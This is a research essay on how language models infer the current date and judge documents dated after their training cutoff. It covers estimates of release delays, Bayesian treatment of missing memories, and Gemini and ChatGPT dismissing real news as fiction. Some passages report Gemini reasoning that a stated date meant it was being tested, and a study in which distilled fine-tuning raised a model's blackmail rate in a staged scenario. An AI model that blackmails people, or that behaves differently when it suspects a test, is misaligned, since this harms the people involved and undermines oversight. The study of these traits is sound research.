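| Target year | System prompt | Year-shifted fine-tuning | Edit of the stated year | Edit of the tenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
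| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Year-shifted fine-tuning seems to have worked for some future dates, but the tense-implied year records only the first crossing point. The researchers also scored the tenses across the whole range by averaging −ln p over the years, where p is the probability of the correct tense. A perfect model scores 0, and one that gives both tenses even odds scores about 0.69. The models shifted to 2029, 2041 and 2058 scored 0.81, 1.24 and 1.52, all worse than even odds. The models with edited tenses scored 0.10 or less.

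The edits are better evidence for separate mechanisms than the experiments on the model's internals, because each edit changed one year and barely changed the other. They aren't conclusive, because the researchers trained each edit on one kind of sentence, and it may have overridden the answer without changing whatever produced it.

The split is also less clear-cut in larger models. When the system prompt gave a new year, Qwen3.5-27B stated that year every time and matched it in tense in 53.3% of cases. Qwen3.5-9B also stated it every time but matched it in tense in only 1.1%. Gemma 3 4B matched the new year more often in tense (39.9%) than in its statements (23.1%). These figures count only exact matches, so a tense-implied year that moved most of the way to the new year still counts as a failure. The largest of these models has 27 billion parameters, and the study doesn't establish how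 far the split persists in the much larger models that most people use.

Even so, a correct answer to "What year is it?" is poor evidence that a model will use that year elsewhere. A developer would learn more by setting tasks whose answers depend on the date. The study also doesn't rule out moving both years. It did not test further pre-training on recent text, but its figures suggest this could move the tense-implied year, since OLMo 2's second stage moved it by two years. Fine-tuning could then set the stated year.

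Researchers who want a model of the distant past have other options. An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, altered models' internal states so that they wrote in the style of earlier eras, but the eras span centuries, so we learn little from the method about a shift of a year or two. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model from scratch on text from 1700 to 1913. Modern example answers would have brought modern language back in during fine-tuning, so they allowed only answers built from the words of a historical source, plus a short list of common function words. These restrictions kept the model consistent but made it less capable. It scored 43% on a test of easy science questions, while a smaller modern model scored 77%.

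### Does the split explain what larger models do?

Large models show a similar gap between what a prompt states and what it implies. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B by giving them an earlier cutoff in the prompt. The models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time on direct questions, such as who was president, but only about 19.2% of the time on questions where a later event mattered indirectly. For example, a model given a 2018 cutoff should say the Tokyo Olympics would take place in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them.

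Models that reason before answering did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3. The tense measure uses only a model's next word, before it can reason, so it may exaggerate how much an old year affects a model that reasons first. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) also improves these prompts by having the model recall relevant knowledge before answering.

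The same split seems to appear in a mistake that chatbots made in January 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Google’s AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, asked several of them whether 2027 was next year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said no, then gave the date as 15 January 2026, worked out that next year would be 2027, and corrected itself. ChatGPT made the same error and also corrected it. "No" is the right answer in every year except 2026, so a model that answers from habit will get this wrong until it writes out the date and uses it.

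The harder case is a model that repeats the date it was given and still doesn't accept it. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk (2026) asked Gemini 3.0 Pro about a recent event involving the vice president. In its reasoning, the model noted that the prompt set the current time to 12 February 2026 and took this as further evidence that someone was testing it with an invented scenario. It then decided to answer as if the search results were real. An old year learned in pre-training could explain why the date seemed strange, but not why the model concluded that the date was false rather than that its own knowledge was old. Gemini 3 also got Landymore's question right, which suggests that answering from an old habit and disbelieving a stated date are different problems.

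Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) supports that distinction. Researchers fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, then asked it to summarise documents dated 2026 and counted how often it doubted that the year was 2026. The doubt persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the example answers, but not when the answers came from Olmo's own data. Both versions had the same pre-training, and in the Stanford study the tense-implied year changed little during ordinary fine-tuning. So an old year from pre-training may be necessary for this kind of doubt, but it can't be sufficient.

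A model can also state the right date and then ignore it for reasons that have little to do with its training data. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested AI agents whose users returned to a conversation after the date of a scheduled event. In 116 of 346 cases, the agent noted in its reasoning that the date had passed but still recommended the outdated plan. The plan came from earlier in the same conversation, so an old year learned in pre-training is unlikely to be the cause.

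## How should a model judge a document dated after its cutoff?

A model may reason badly from today's date even when it is given the date, and many programs don't provide it. The model can handle both problems with ordinary probability. It can estimate the present date from its training cutoff and from how long developers take to release and retire models. It can then estimate how likely it would be to remember a reported event if the event were real. If the event is dated after the cutoff, the model wouldn't remember it whether or not it happened.

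### Estimating the present date

If the context contains no date, the model can estimate the current date by adding the delay before release and the time since release to its training cutoff. It can estimate both intervals from what it has read about earlier models.

The delays vary a good deal. The dates in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* imply a delay of two months, and those in Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* imply one of nearly 13 months. The table shows the ten models on Jozefiak's list that have a published cutoff. Where a developer gives only the month of the cutoff, the delay runs from the end of that month.

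| Model | Training cutoff | Release | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 February 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 5.0 |
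| Grok 4.6 | 1 February 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 6.4 |
| Llama 4 | August 2024 | 5 April 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12.6 |

The median delay between a model's cutoff and its release is just under five months. Knowing the developer narrows the range only a little, because the delay varies between models from the same developer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June, a delay of about four months. The delay was about two months for that model's successor, released 12 weeks later. Google's delay grew by three months between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it gives both models the same cutoff.

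Several models from 2024 and 2025 had longer delays between cutoff and release. In the dates that Pęzik and colleagues collected, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o came out 10 months after its cutoff, Llama 3.3 after 11 months and gpt-oss-120b after 12. The training data of a model trained in 2026 mostly covers models like these, so the model may overestimate its own delay.

Developers then keep a model in service for a year or more. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the Claude models it retired in 2026 had served for 12 to 25 months, going by the dates in their names. Based on Anthropic's published cutoffs, their knowledge was roughly 15 to 32 months old at retirement. Some models last much longer. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose training text ended five years earlier, in September 2021.

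Many programs keep using a model until it stops working. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) searched public code on GitHub for changes that moved a program off a retired model, and estimated that 82% came after the shutdown date. Some of these programs may have been idle, since coders who checked a sample by hand classed only 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs to a live product. Such programs reach a model through the API, where the model sees the date only if the developer supplies it. A model with no date in its context may therefore be more likely than average to be an old model in a neglected program.

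Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep running it, so nobody can retire it. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), a survey of internet-facing servers that run such models, recorded Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, on 360 of 362 days. The survey counts servers that offer a model, whether or not anyone is using it, but its results are still a good reason to give the estimate a long upper tail.

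Use also seems to be heaviest early on. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them, and counted only papers that had used a model to produce their results. Use peaked four years after release for models released in 2019, and after 18 months for those released in 2023. Papers take months to write and publish, so actual use presumably peaked sooner. The time to peak shrank by 27% with each later year of release. If that continued, use of models released in 2026 would peak about seven months after release.

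A model can estimate with simple arithmetic that the present is well past its cutoff. Halfway through a 12-month service life, Claude Fable 5.1 would be 8 months past its cutoff and Gemini 3.1 Pro would be 19 months past. Halfway through a 24-month service life, the figures would be 14 and 25 months.

A model can also use these figures to estimate a range for the current date. Suppose a model has a cutoff of June 2026 and doesn't know its own delay. Suppose also, for illustration, that the delay is equally likely to be any of the ten on Jozefiak's list, and that the conversation is equally likely to happen at any time in the 18 months after release. The middle estimate of the current date is then about the start of September 2027, 14 months after the cutoff. There is an 80% chance that the true date falls between early January 2027 and late April 2028. The chance that it is still 2026 is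 about 9%, compared with 62% for 2027 and 28% for 2028.

If use instead declines steadily from the day of release to nothing after 18 months, the middle estimate moves back to May 2027. But 2027 is still the most likely year, at 72%, and 2026 rises only to 17%. So the model's best answer to "What year is it?" is 2027, even though its training text ends in 2026. That answer will be wrong for anyone who asks in the first few months after release, but over the whole time the model is in use, it will be right far more often than 2026.

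A model's estimate of the current date can be too early for two reasons. First, models tend to place their own cutoff too early, so a model that has to infer its cutoff should move its whole range of estimates later. Second, van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year implied by a model's verb tenses is close to its cutoff, so the model has to use reasoning to add the delay between cutoff and release and the time since release.

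Evidence in the context should override all of this. A developer can state the date, as Anthropic does in the system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic also asks the model to answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would when talking to someone from the current date. Without a stated date, the model can look at receipts, file timestamps, software versions and news articles. The present can't be earlier than the day a genuine document was written, and it is probably not much later than the newest one, since people mostly ask about recent things.

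### Why a guess is better than a refusal

A model with no clock can estimate the date instead of just saying that it doesn't know, as long as it explains the estimate. If it says "It's probably 2027, but I have no clock and my training data ends in June 2026", the user learns how it arrived at the year and can correct it in a few words. Anthropic says that an honest model should admit when it doesn't know an answer instead of guessing, but it says so about invented facts, which a user can't distinguish from real ones, and this answer doesn't invent any.

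A model that refuses to estimate the current date still needs one to work out someone's age, decide whether a warranty has expired, or put a year into a search for the best current laptops. It will probably fall back on the last year its training data covers well, and the user won't see this. It may also fail to search at all. Google advises developers to use its search tool for anything later than Gemini 3's January 2025 cutoff, but a model that assumes it is still January 2025 has no reason to search for anything later.

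A model should fit its answer to the request. If someone asks what year it is, the model should give a year, perhaps with a sentence of explanation. A legal deadline requires the real date, so the model should look it up or ask. If a user has already said they know the model can't be sure and want its best guess anyway, the model should name one year.

### What missing memory is worth

A model may read a report of a major event that it has no memory of. Whether that should count against the report depends on when the event is said to have happened.

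Suppose a model with a cutoff of June 2026 reads 1,000 reports of major events in 2023, from a source that is right 95% of the time. About 950 of the events are real. If the model remembers 98% of real major events from 2023, it will fail to recall 19 of these, along with the 50 that never happened. Only 19 of those 69 unrecognised reports are true. So if the model doesn't recall the event in one of these reports, it should put the chance that the report is true at 19 in 69, or about 28%.

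Now suppose the same source reports 1,000 events from October 2026, of which 950 are real and 50 are invented. The model remembers none of them, so failing to recognise a report doesn't change the 95% chance that it's true.

Both calculations are examples of Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

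odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Before the model consults its memory, the source's record gives odds of 19 to 1 that a reported event is real. For a major event in 2023, the chance that the model has no memory of it is 2% if the event is real and 100% if someone invented it. Having no memory of the event therefore lowers the odds to 19 × 0.02, or 0.38 to 1, which is a 28% chance that it is real. For an event after the cutoff, both chances are 100%, so having no memory of it leaves the odds at 19 to 1.

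The weight a model should give to a missing memory therefore depends on how likely it would have been to remember the event. The figures in the table are illustrative, and the source is right 95% of the time in every row.

| Reported event | Chance of remembering it if real | Chance that the report is true, given no memory |
|---|---|---|
| Major event, years before the cutoff | 98% | 28% |
| Ordinary national news, years before the cutoff | 60% | 88% |
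| Major event in the last two months before the cutoff | 30% | 93% |
| Local news from a poorly covered country, years before the cutoff | 5% | 95% |
| Any event after the cutoff | 0% | 95% |

Memory gaps are common even for well-covered periods. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 about news up to February 2023, the period it knew best, it declined to answer 29% of the questions, and it declined 47% for the period from then to December 2024. Many of those questions asked for small details, and a model should remember a war or a change of government far more reliably. Still, a gap is strong evidence against a report only if it is striking, such as no trace of a major event from years before the cutoff.

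A model that applies the 2023 calculation to an event from October 2026 will put the chance at 28% when it should be 95%, and will reject most of the real news it reads. It can avoid this without trusting every new document. If the source were right only 30% of the time, the chance would stay at 30% after the model searched its memory.

A model's memory can still provide evidence against a new report. Suppose an article from October 2026 describes the opening of a 40-kilometre bridge. The model couldn't remember the opening, but such a bridge takes years to build, so the model should remember the plans and the construction. If it doesn't, that is evidence against the article. A report can also contradict something the model remembers that can't have changed. For example, an interview from October 2026 with someone who died in 2019 is suspicious whatever the model's cutoff. The report of a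 finance minister's resignation is different because, although the model remembers the old minister, ministers do resign.

### The months around the cutoff

The calculations above assume a sharp cutoff, but a real model's knowledge tapers off. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* gives a training cutoff and a reliable knowledge cutoff for five models, and the two dates are one to six months apart. The training text may contain a lot about an event from those months or almost nothing.

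If the model is unsure whether its training text covers an event, it can average over both possibilities. Suppose a source reports an event from April 2026, and the model estimates a 50% chance that its text covers that month reasonably well. If it does, the model would have a 40% chance of remembering the event, and if it doesn't, no chance. The overall chance of remembering is 20%, so having no memory multiplies the odds that the event happened by 0.8. If the source's report was 95% likely to be true, that lowers the probability to about 94%.

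A model should also be somewhat cautious about its memories of the months just before its cutoff. News reports written in the first days after an event often contain mistakes that later reports correct, and a model whose training text ends soon after the event will have seen mainly the early reports. If a post-cutoff document contradicts the model's memory of such an event, the document may well be more accurate.

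### Surprising news

Even if a model doesn't count its lack of memory of an event as evidence against a report, it might reject the report because the event seems too unlikely. Surprise is a reasonable ground for doubt, but it is easy to rely on too much.

A model should expect that some startling things have happened since its cutoff, even though each one was very unlikely. Suppose that 500 such things could happen in the 18 months after the cutoff, such as the death of a particular leader or the collapse of a particular bank, and that each has a 1% chance. On average, five will happen. If they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

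Pęzik and colleagues collected about seven unpredictable news questions a week, a rate that would produce roughly 550 in 18 months. Most concerned minor matters, but the shooting of the head of UnitedHealthcare outside a New York hotel would have looked like fiction to a model whose training text ended a month earlier. A model with an 18-month-old cutoff would therefore have reason to be suspicious of a digest of recent news that contained nothing surprising.

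The other mistake is to look only at how unlikely the event is. Bayes' rule also includes the chance that someone would publish this particular report if it were false. A lottery in which people choose 6 numbers out of 49 has about 14 million possible results, so the winning numbers had a 1 in 14 million chance of being drawn. When a newspaper prints them, readers rightly believe it. If the newspaper makes a mistake one time in 1,000, it could print any of about 14 million wrong results, so the chance that it would print these particular numbers by mistake is also tiny. The 1 in 14 million factor applies about equally to true and false reports, so it nearly cancels, and the printed numbers are right 99.9% of the time.

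A printer's error in a lottery result is as likely to produce one set of numbers as another, but people who invent news choose stories that will attract attention, flatter a political side or move a share price. The more reason someone would have to invent a report, the more a model should count its strangeness against it. A report that a celebrity has secretly died deserves more suspicion than a report that a mid-sized Danish shipping firm has bought a Portuguese cement works. The purchase is at least as hard to predict, but few people would have reason to make it up.

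### When several sources agree

A second report can make an unlikely event believable if it is independent of the first. Suppose an event had a 1% chance of happening, or odds of 1 to 99, and an unfamiliar website is 20 times as likely to report it if it happened as if it didn't. One such report brings the odds to 20 to 99. A second independent report brings them to 400 to 99, and a third multiplies them by 20 again. A copy of the first report barely changes the odds, because whoever copied it would have done so whether it was true or false.

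| Number of reports | Chance of the event, if the reports are independent | Chance of the event, if the others copy the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 17% |
| 3 | 99% | 17% |

A careful national newspaper would be much better evidence than the website, because it would very rarely print this particular story if it were false. Copies of a story can add a little evidence too, if the editors who copy it sometimes check it first.

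Counting search results is therefore a poor test. Pęzik and colleagues drew their questions from stories that ten outlets had reported on average, so ten matching articles are normal for real news. But ten articles may be one news agency's text under ten headlines. Copies tend to share quotations, figures and spelling mistakes, while independent reports are more likely to cite different witnesses or documents and to disagree about minor details. The best evidence often comes from someone with separate access to the facts. If an article reports that a minister has resigned, the government's list of ministers is better evidence than five more articles.

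The multiplication also fails if one person controls everything the model can read. Three invented articles pasted in by the same user count as one source. Live search results are harder to fake, but someone who builds a simulated internet for a model can fake those too.

### The date, the document and the claim

"Is this document real?" combines three questions: whether its date is right, whether it came from its supposed author, and whether its claims are true. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

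| Document | Is the date right? | Is it authentic? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's press release from October 2026 that exaggerates its sales | Yes | Yes | No |
| An article from 2022 about who runs a bank, with a 2026 date because the site's owner fixed a typo | No | Yes | It was in 2022, but may not be now |
| A letter that someone forged in October 2026 in a ministry's name, announcing a tax rise that parliament really had passed | Yes | No | Yes |
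| An invented news story with a made-up date | No | No | No |

A model needs separate evidence for a document's date, its authenticity, and the truth of its claims. To estimate the date, it can look at the latest event the document mentions, the dates of pages that link to it, and any record of revisions. It can judge authenticity mostly by how the document reached it. A page that the model's search tool fetched from a ministry's own website is much better evidence than the same text in an email. To assess a claim, the model can consider whether the author was in a position to know, how often the author has been right, and whether independent sources agree.

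Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to an article being from a certain newspaper, and the newspaper is right about such things 90% of the time. Suppose also that if the article is forged, its claim still has a 30% chance of being true. The chance that the claim is true is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 87%. Most of the doubt here comes from the newspaper's own errors, so a model that considers only forgery would miss the larger risk.

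When a model judges a document's report of an event, the date of the event matters chiefly because it determines which of the model's memories are relevant. If the model has no memory of the event, that may count against the report, but only if the event took place before the cutoff. The event's date may differ from the document's. For example, if an article from October 2026 includes a claim that a well-known company went bankrupt in 2021, the model's memory of 2021 is as good a check as ever.

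A claim can also become false between the time someone writes it and the time a model reads it. Kim describes a case in which Google had planned to shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 31 March 2026, but in early March postponed the shutdown to 1 June. A Google page from February giving the March date would have been authentic, correctly dated and accurate when published. A model that relied on it in April would still have given a programmer the wrong shutdown date.

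The chance that a document is out of date depends on its age and on how quickly the facts change. Suppose finance ministers in some country stay in office for 30 months on average and are equally likely to leave in any month. If a report names a new minister, the chance that she has left t months later is 1 − e^(−t/30). For a report from 14 October 2026, this is about 5% on 5 December 2026 and about 30% at the start of September 2027. If it is really December 2026, a model that believes the report but estimates the date as around September 2027 will therefore be less sure than it should be that she is still the minister.

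A document newer than the model's cutoff may still be out of date, and a document in the context may be older than what the model knows. If a user supplies a price list from 2023, for example, a model with a 2026 cutoff may know that the prices have changed. In either case, the answer should mention the date of the information it relies on. Llama 3.1 70B didn't do this when Pęzik and colleagues asked it whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. It relied on older, less protective American thresholds and didn't mention that its knowledge might be out of date. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, after the model's cutoff. European and American rules differ, so the model could have been out of date about one and right about the other. If it had named the country and year of its standard, a reader could have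 noticed the problem.

### Does this make a model easy to fool?

If a model never counts missing memory against a post-cutoff event, it might seem easy to deceive with a false story dated after the cutoff. A model that distrusted everything it couldn't confirm from memory would be much harder to deceive.

The usual reply is that a model can accept an article's October 2026 date and still doubt every claim in it. That is true, but it doesn't show what the model loses by ignoring gaps in its memory.

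A model has no memory of events after its cutoff, so a rule that rejects reports of unfamiliar events blocks true and false ones at the same rate. Dropping the rule therefore doesn't make the model any worse at telling them apart. Checking sources can work better. Suppose again that 5 in every 100 new documents are false, and that a check on where they came from catches 4 of those while wrongly flagging 3 of the genuine ones. The model would then accept 92 genuine documents and one false one.

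A model that remembers 2023 well will recognize that a major scandal dated to that year is invented, but its memory won't help if the scandal is dated to October 2026, after its cutoff. Distrusting all new events would catch the lie, but the model would also reject every true scandal since its cutoff. It should instead rely more heavily on its other checks. A post-cutoff claim from an unknown source should start with low odds and keep them unless something supports it.

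The starting odds that a document is genuine should also depend on the setting. A news article that a model finds by searching a major newspaper's site is very probably genuine. An unsolicited email asking an AI agent to send money to a new account may well be a fraud, and a recent date doesn't change that. A model that assigns both the same odds has misjudged the risk of fraud, an error unrelated to its training cutoff.

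A better version of the objection concerns training. Developers train a model on examples because they can't build Bayes' rule into it, and if the new document turns out to be right in many of those examples, the model might learn to believe documents in general. Experiments are needed to find out whether that happens. The argument about dates and claims can't settle it, but it does suggest what the examples should contain. They should include some recent documents that are genuine but false and some that are forged, so that a model can't do well just by believing whatever has a recent date.

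### When to answer, attribute or check further

Once a model has roughly estimated how likely a claim is to be true, it can state the claim as fact, attribute it to its source, or look for more evidence first. The choice depends on how serious an error would be as well as how likely, because a 5% chance of error matters far more in some cases than in others.

A rough test is to multiply the chance that the claim is false by the harm of acting on it if it is, and compare the result with the cost of checking. Suppose a company's AI agent reads a message, dated four months after the agent's cutoff, that gives new bank details for a supplier, and the agent is 95% sure the message is genuine. If it is about to pay the supplier $200,000 and couldn't get the money back, the expected loss is 5% of $200,000, or $10,000. A phone call to the supplier costs almost nothing, so the agent should arrange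 one before it pays. If the bank would reverse a mistaken payment for a $100 fee, the expected loss would be $5, and the agent could reasonably pay at once and tell its user what it had relied on.

For most questions about recent news, the model only needs to attribute the claim to its source. "The paper reported on 14 October that she had taken over as finance minister" is useful even to a reader who doubts the paper, and it includes the date in case things have changed. Attributing every sentence would be tiresome, so when several independent sources agree on something that is unlikely to have changed, the model can simply state it. If a user wants a summary of an article, the model needs to report its contents accurately but usually doesn't need to decide whether they are true.

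Attributing a claim to its source works because a person reads the attribution and decides. An agent that transfers money or deletes files can't qualify its actions this way, so it must act, check or wait. If it can't check the claim and couldn't undo the action, it should leave the decision to a person and explain what it couldn't confirm. Often it can also choose a more reversible version of the action, such as moving files to an archive instead of deleting them.

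Under the same test, a model should sometimes act on a claim that is probably false. Suppose a parent shows a model a notice, dated after the model's cutoff, warning that a batch of baby formula is contaminated. The model has never heard of the recall and, because the notice looks amateurish, puts the chance that the recall is real at 10%. Setting the tin aside costs the parent a few dollars, while a contaminated batch could make the child seriously ill. The model should tell the parent not to use the tin until they have checked with the manufacturer or the food safety agency. If it can search, it should also look for the recall itself.

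## Why do some models treat recent news as fiction?

A model that followed the reasoning above would believe most real news from after its cutoff. Several widely used models have instead told users that real events never happened, or have answered correctly while reasoning that the news was satire or a simulation. Google DeepMind has traced this behaviour in its Gemini models largely to the example answers they learned to imitate, but how it first arose is still unclear.

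### Incidents from 2025 and 2026

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (Storyboard18, 2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model a day earlier and that it would not accept that the year was 2025, even when he showed it news articles, images and Wikipedia entries. According to his posts, quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model insisted that it was 2024, replied that he had made the evidence with generative AI, and pointed out supposed "dead giveaways". Karpathy then realised that the search tool had been off. When he switched it on, the model checked the web and apologised, saying "My internal clock was wrong."

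Karpathy had supplied all the evidence himself, so the model had some reason to trust its own search tool more. But it shouldn't have needed his evidence or the search tool to rule out 2024, because its knowledge runs to January 2025. In its apology, the model said its training data ended in 2024, but even with that cutoff, the usual delay before release would have made 2025 much more likely than 2024.

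Three months later, Gemini 3.0 Pro still reasoned this way with search switched on, although its answers were mostly right. When jefftk asked who led the Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning treated the 2026 dates and the references to a second Trump term as signs of "alternate reality or satire". When he asked which language models were at the frontier, it classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real products, as speculation. He also asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far. The model considered a wrong system clock, a request for predictions, and "a future model with future data". The last was close to the truth, but the model then assumed that he wanted a forecast written as if it were news.

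Google shows users a summary of the model's reasoning, so the exact words may not be the model's own. But the same theme came up in four unrelated questions, so it is unlikely to come from the summaries. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* also describes another user who asked Gemini 3 Pro to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI, which the model treated as fiction.

jefftk found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end, at the cost of extra time and text. In other tasks, the same mistake can spoil the work. A user of Google's AI Studio showed Gemini a picture of a log with a 2026 date, and the model took the date for a bug, as the user explains in the forum thread *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, another user describes asking Google's coding agent to convert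 a website. The agent offered to add references about a current war, and every link it supplied was dead. The ordinary Gemini website gave the same user several working links, perhaps because it searched and the coding agent did not.

ChatGPT's best-known failure of this kind came after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. The magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it within hours, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture and suggested that the user had seen misinformation or "hypothetical scenarios". Claude first said that no such thing had happened as of its January 2025 cutoff, but then searched, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events, as Wired recounts in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. Google's chatbot also answered correctly,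 as Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

ChatGPT and Perplexity could both search the web but answered incorrectly. Two days later, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched and answered correctly. In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), the centre points out that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so an old cutoff can't explain the difference. The centre blames the automatic systems that decide when a question needs a search. Perplexity's spokesperson similarly told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as likely fraud. The centre objects most to the tone of the denials, which implied that users with accurate information had fallen for a hoax.

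The Tow Center's explanation doesn't cover every case. Republic World (2026), an Indian news site, asked ChatGPT whether Donald Trump had captured Maduro. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture but presented the reports as speculative. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the news.

An earlier mistake by Google looks similar but probably had a different cause. In May 2025, a user asked Google Search whether it was 2025. The AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes above the search results, said that it was 2024. Android Authority (2025) noted that the day and month were right, and later reported that Google had fixed the answer. Search Engine Land (2025) found one overview that said it both was and wasn't 2025, and another that cited "a calendar" for the year 2024. The answers themselves were wrong even though the model had search results to draw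 on, but nothing in them suggests that the model treated those results as a trick. It may have relied on an old page or on an old year from its training.

These incidents involve at least two faults. ChatGPT's first reply about Maduro treated missing memory as proof that nothing had happened, and a search would probably have corrected it. In February 2026, Gemini had the search results and the date in its context but still responded as if they might be false, so more searching would probably not have helped.

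### How DeepMind traced the doubt

The most direct evidence about the cause comes from experiments on Gemini's and Olmo's answers, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in June 2026. The researchers measured date disbelief with 800 prompts, each asking a model to summarise a document dated 2026. Another language model read the reasoning and the summary and judged whether either expressed doubt that it was really 2026. The score is the percentage of responses that expressed such doubt. Summarising a document doesn't require a model to decide whether it is true, so any doubt about the year is the model's own addition.

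The researchers found that Gemini 3 Flash doubted the date after supervised fine-tuning on Google's examples, while Olmo 3 did not after fine-tuning on the Allen Institute's. The two assistants had different base models, and their fine-tuning examples had different prompts and answers. Any of these three differences could have caused the result, so the researchers changed each one separately.

Researchers trained several copies of Gemini 3 Flash's base model on the same 10,000 Olmo prompts but gave each copy answers from a different source. One copy learned from the answers in Olmo's data, written by two older reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Others learned from answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro or by one of two models from Chinese developers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The model that writes the answers is called the teacher, and the model that imitates them is called the student.

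Gemini 3.1 Pro's student doubted the date, but the students of Olmo, Kimi and GLM did not. Their training differed only in the teachers' answers, so those answers must have caused the difference.

The researchers then mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers, choosing one at random for each prompt. The student's doubt rose smoothly with the share of answers from Gemini. To find out whether some answers mattered more than others, they picked out the 734 prompts (about 7% of the total) for which either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date.

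Replacing Gemini's answers to those 734 prompts with Olmo's removed the doubt, even though the other 9,266 answers were still Gemini's. But deleting the 734 prompts barely changed the doubt. In the reverse swap, a student trained on Gemini's answers to the 734 prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest did doubt the date.

This may seem paradoxical, because both changes remove the same Gemini answers. A simple calculation with invented weights shows how it could happen. Suppose a student's tendency to doubt the date is a weighted average of its teachers' tendencies, and the answers that mention the date carry 90% of the weight whenever they are present. The last column gives the student's doubt as a percentage of the doubt in a student taught entirely by Gemini.

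| Answers to the 734 date-mentioning prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 | What DeepMind found | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Doubt | 100% |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Doubt removed | 10% |
| Deleted | Gemini's | Almost as much doubt as before | 100% |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Doubt | 90% |
| Deleted | Olmo's | Almost no change from Olmo's answers alone | 0% |
| Olmo's | Olmo's | No sign of the behaviour | 0% |

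In this model, deleting the answers that mention dates removes most of the evidence about how to treat dates, but the rest still comes from Gemini, so the average does not change. Olmo's answers shift the average the other way. A random half-and-half mixture would come out at 50%, which fits the smooth rise the researchers saw.

The comparison also shows that Olmo's 734 answers affect how the student treats dates. If they had no effect, replacing Gemini's answers with them would have given the same result as deleting the prompts. They must train the student to accept dates, or at least to respond to them without expressing doubt.

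### What a student learns from its teacher

Developers commonly use an existing model to write examples for a new one, because this is much cheaper than paying people to write them. They can then delete the examples that show a fault. DeepMind's result suggests that the new model can still pick up the fault, even when every example that touches on the subject is removed. The researchers call traits that pass between models in this way hereditary.

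Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, found the same pattern in other behaviour. He had Gemma 4, an open model from Google, answer 20,000 of Olmo's prompts, and fine-tuned Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on the answers. The fine-tuning raised Nemotron's rate of blackmail from about 5% to 26% in a staged scenario where a model can blackmail someone over an affair. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, but keeping them and replacing Gemma's answers to them with those of a model that seldom blackmails cut it to 9%.

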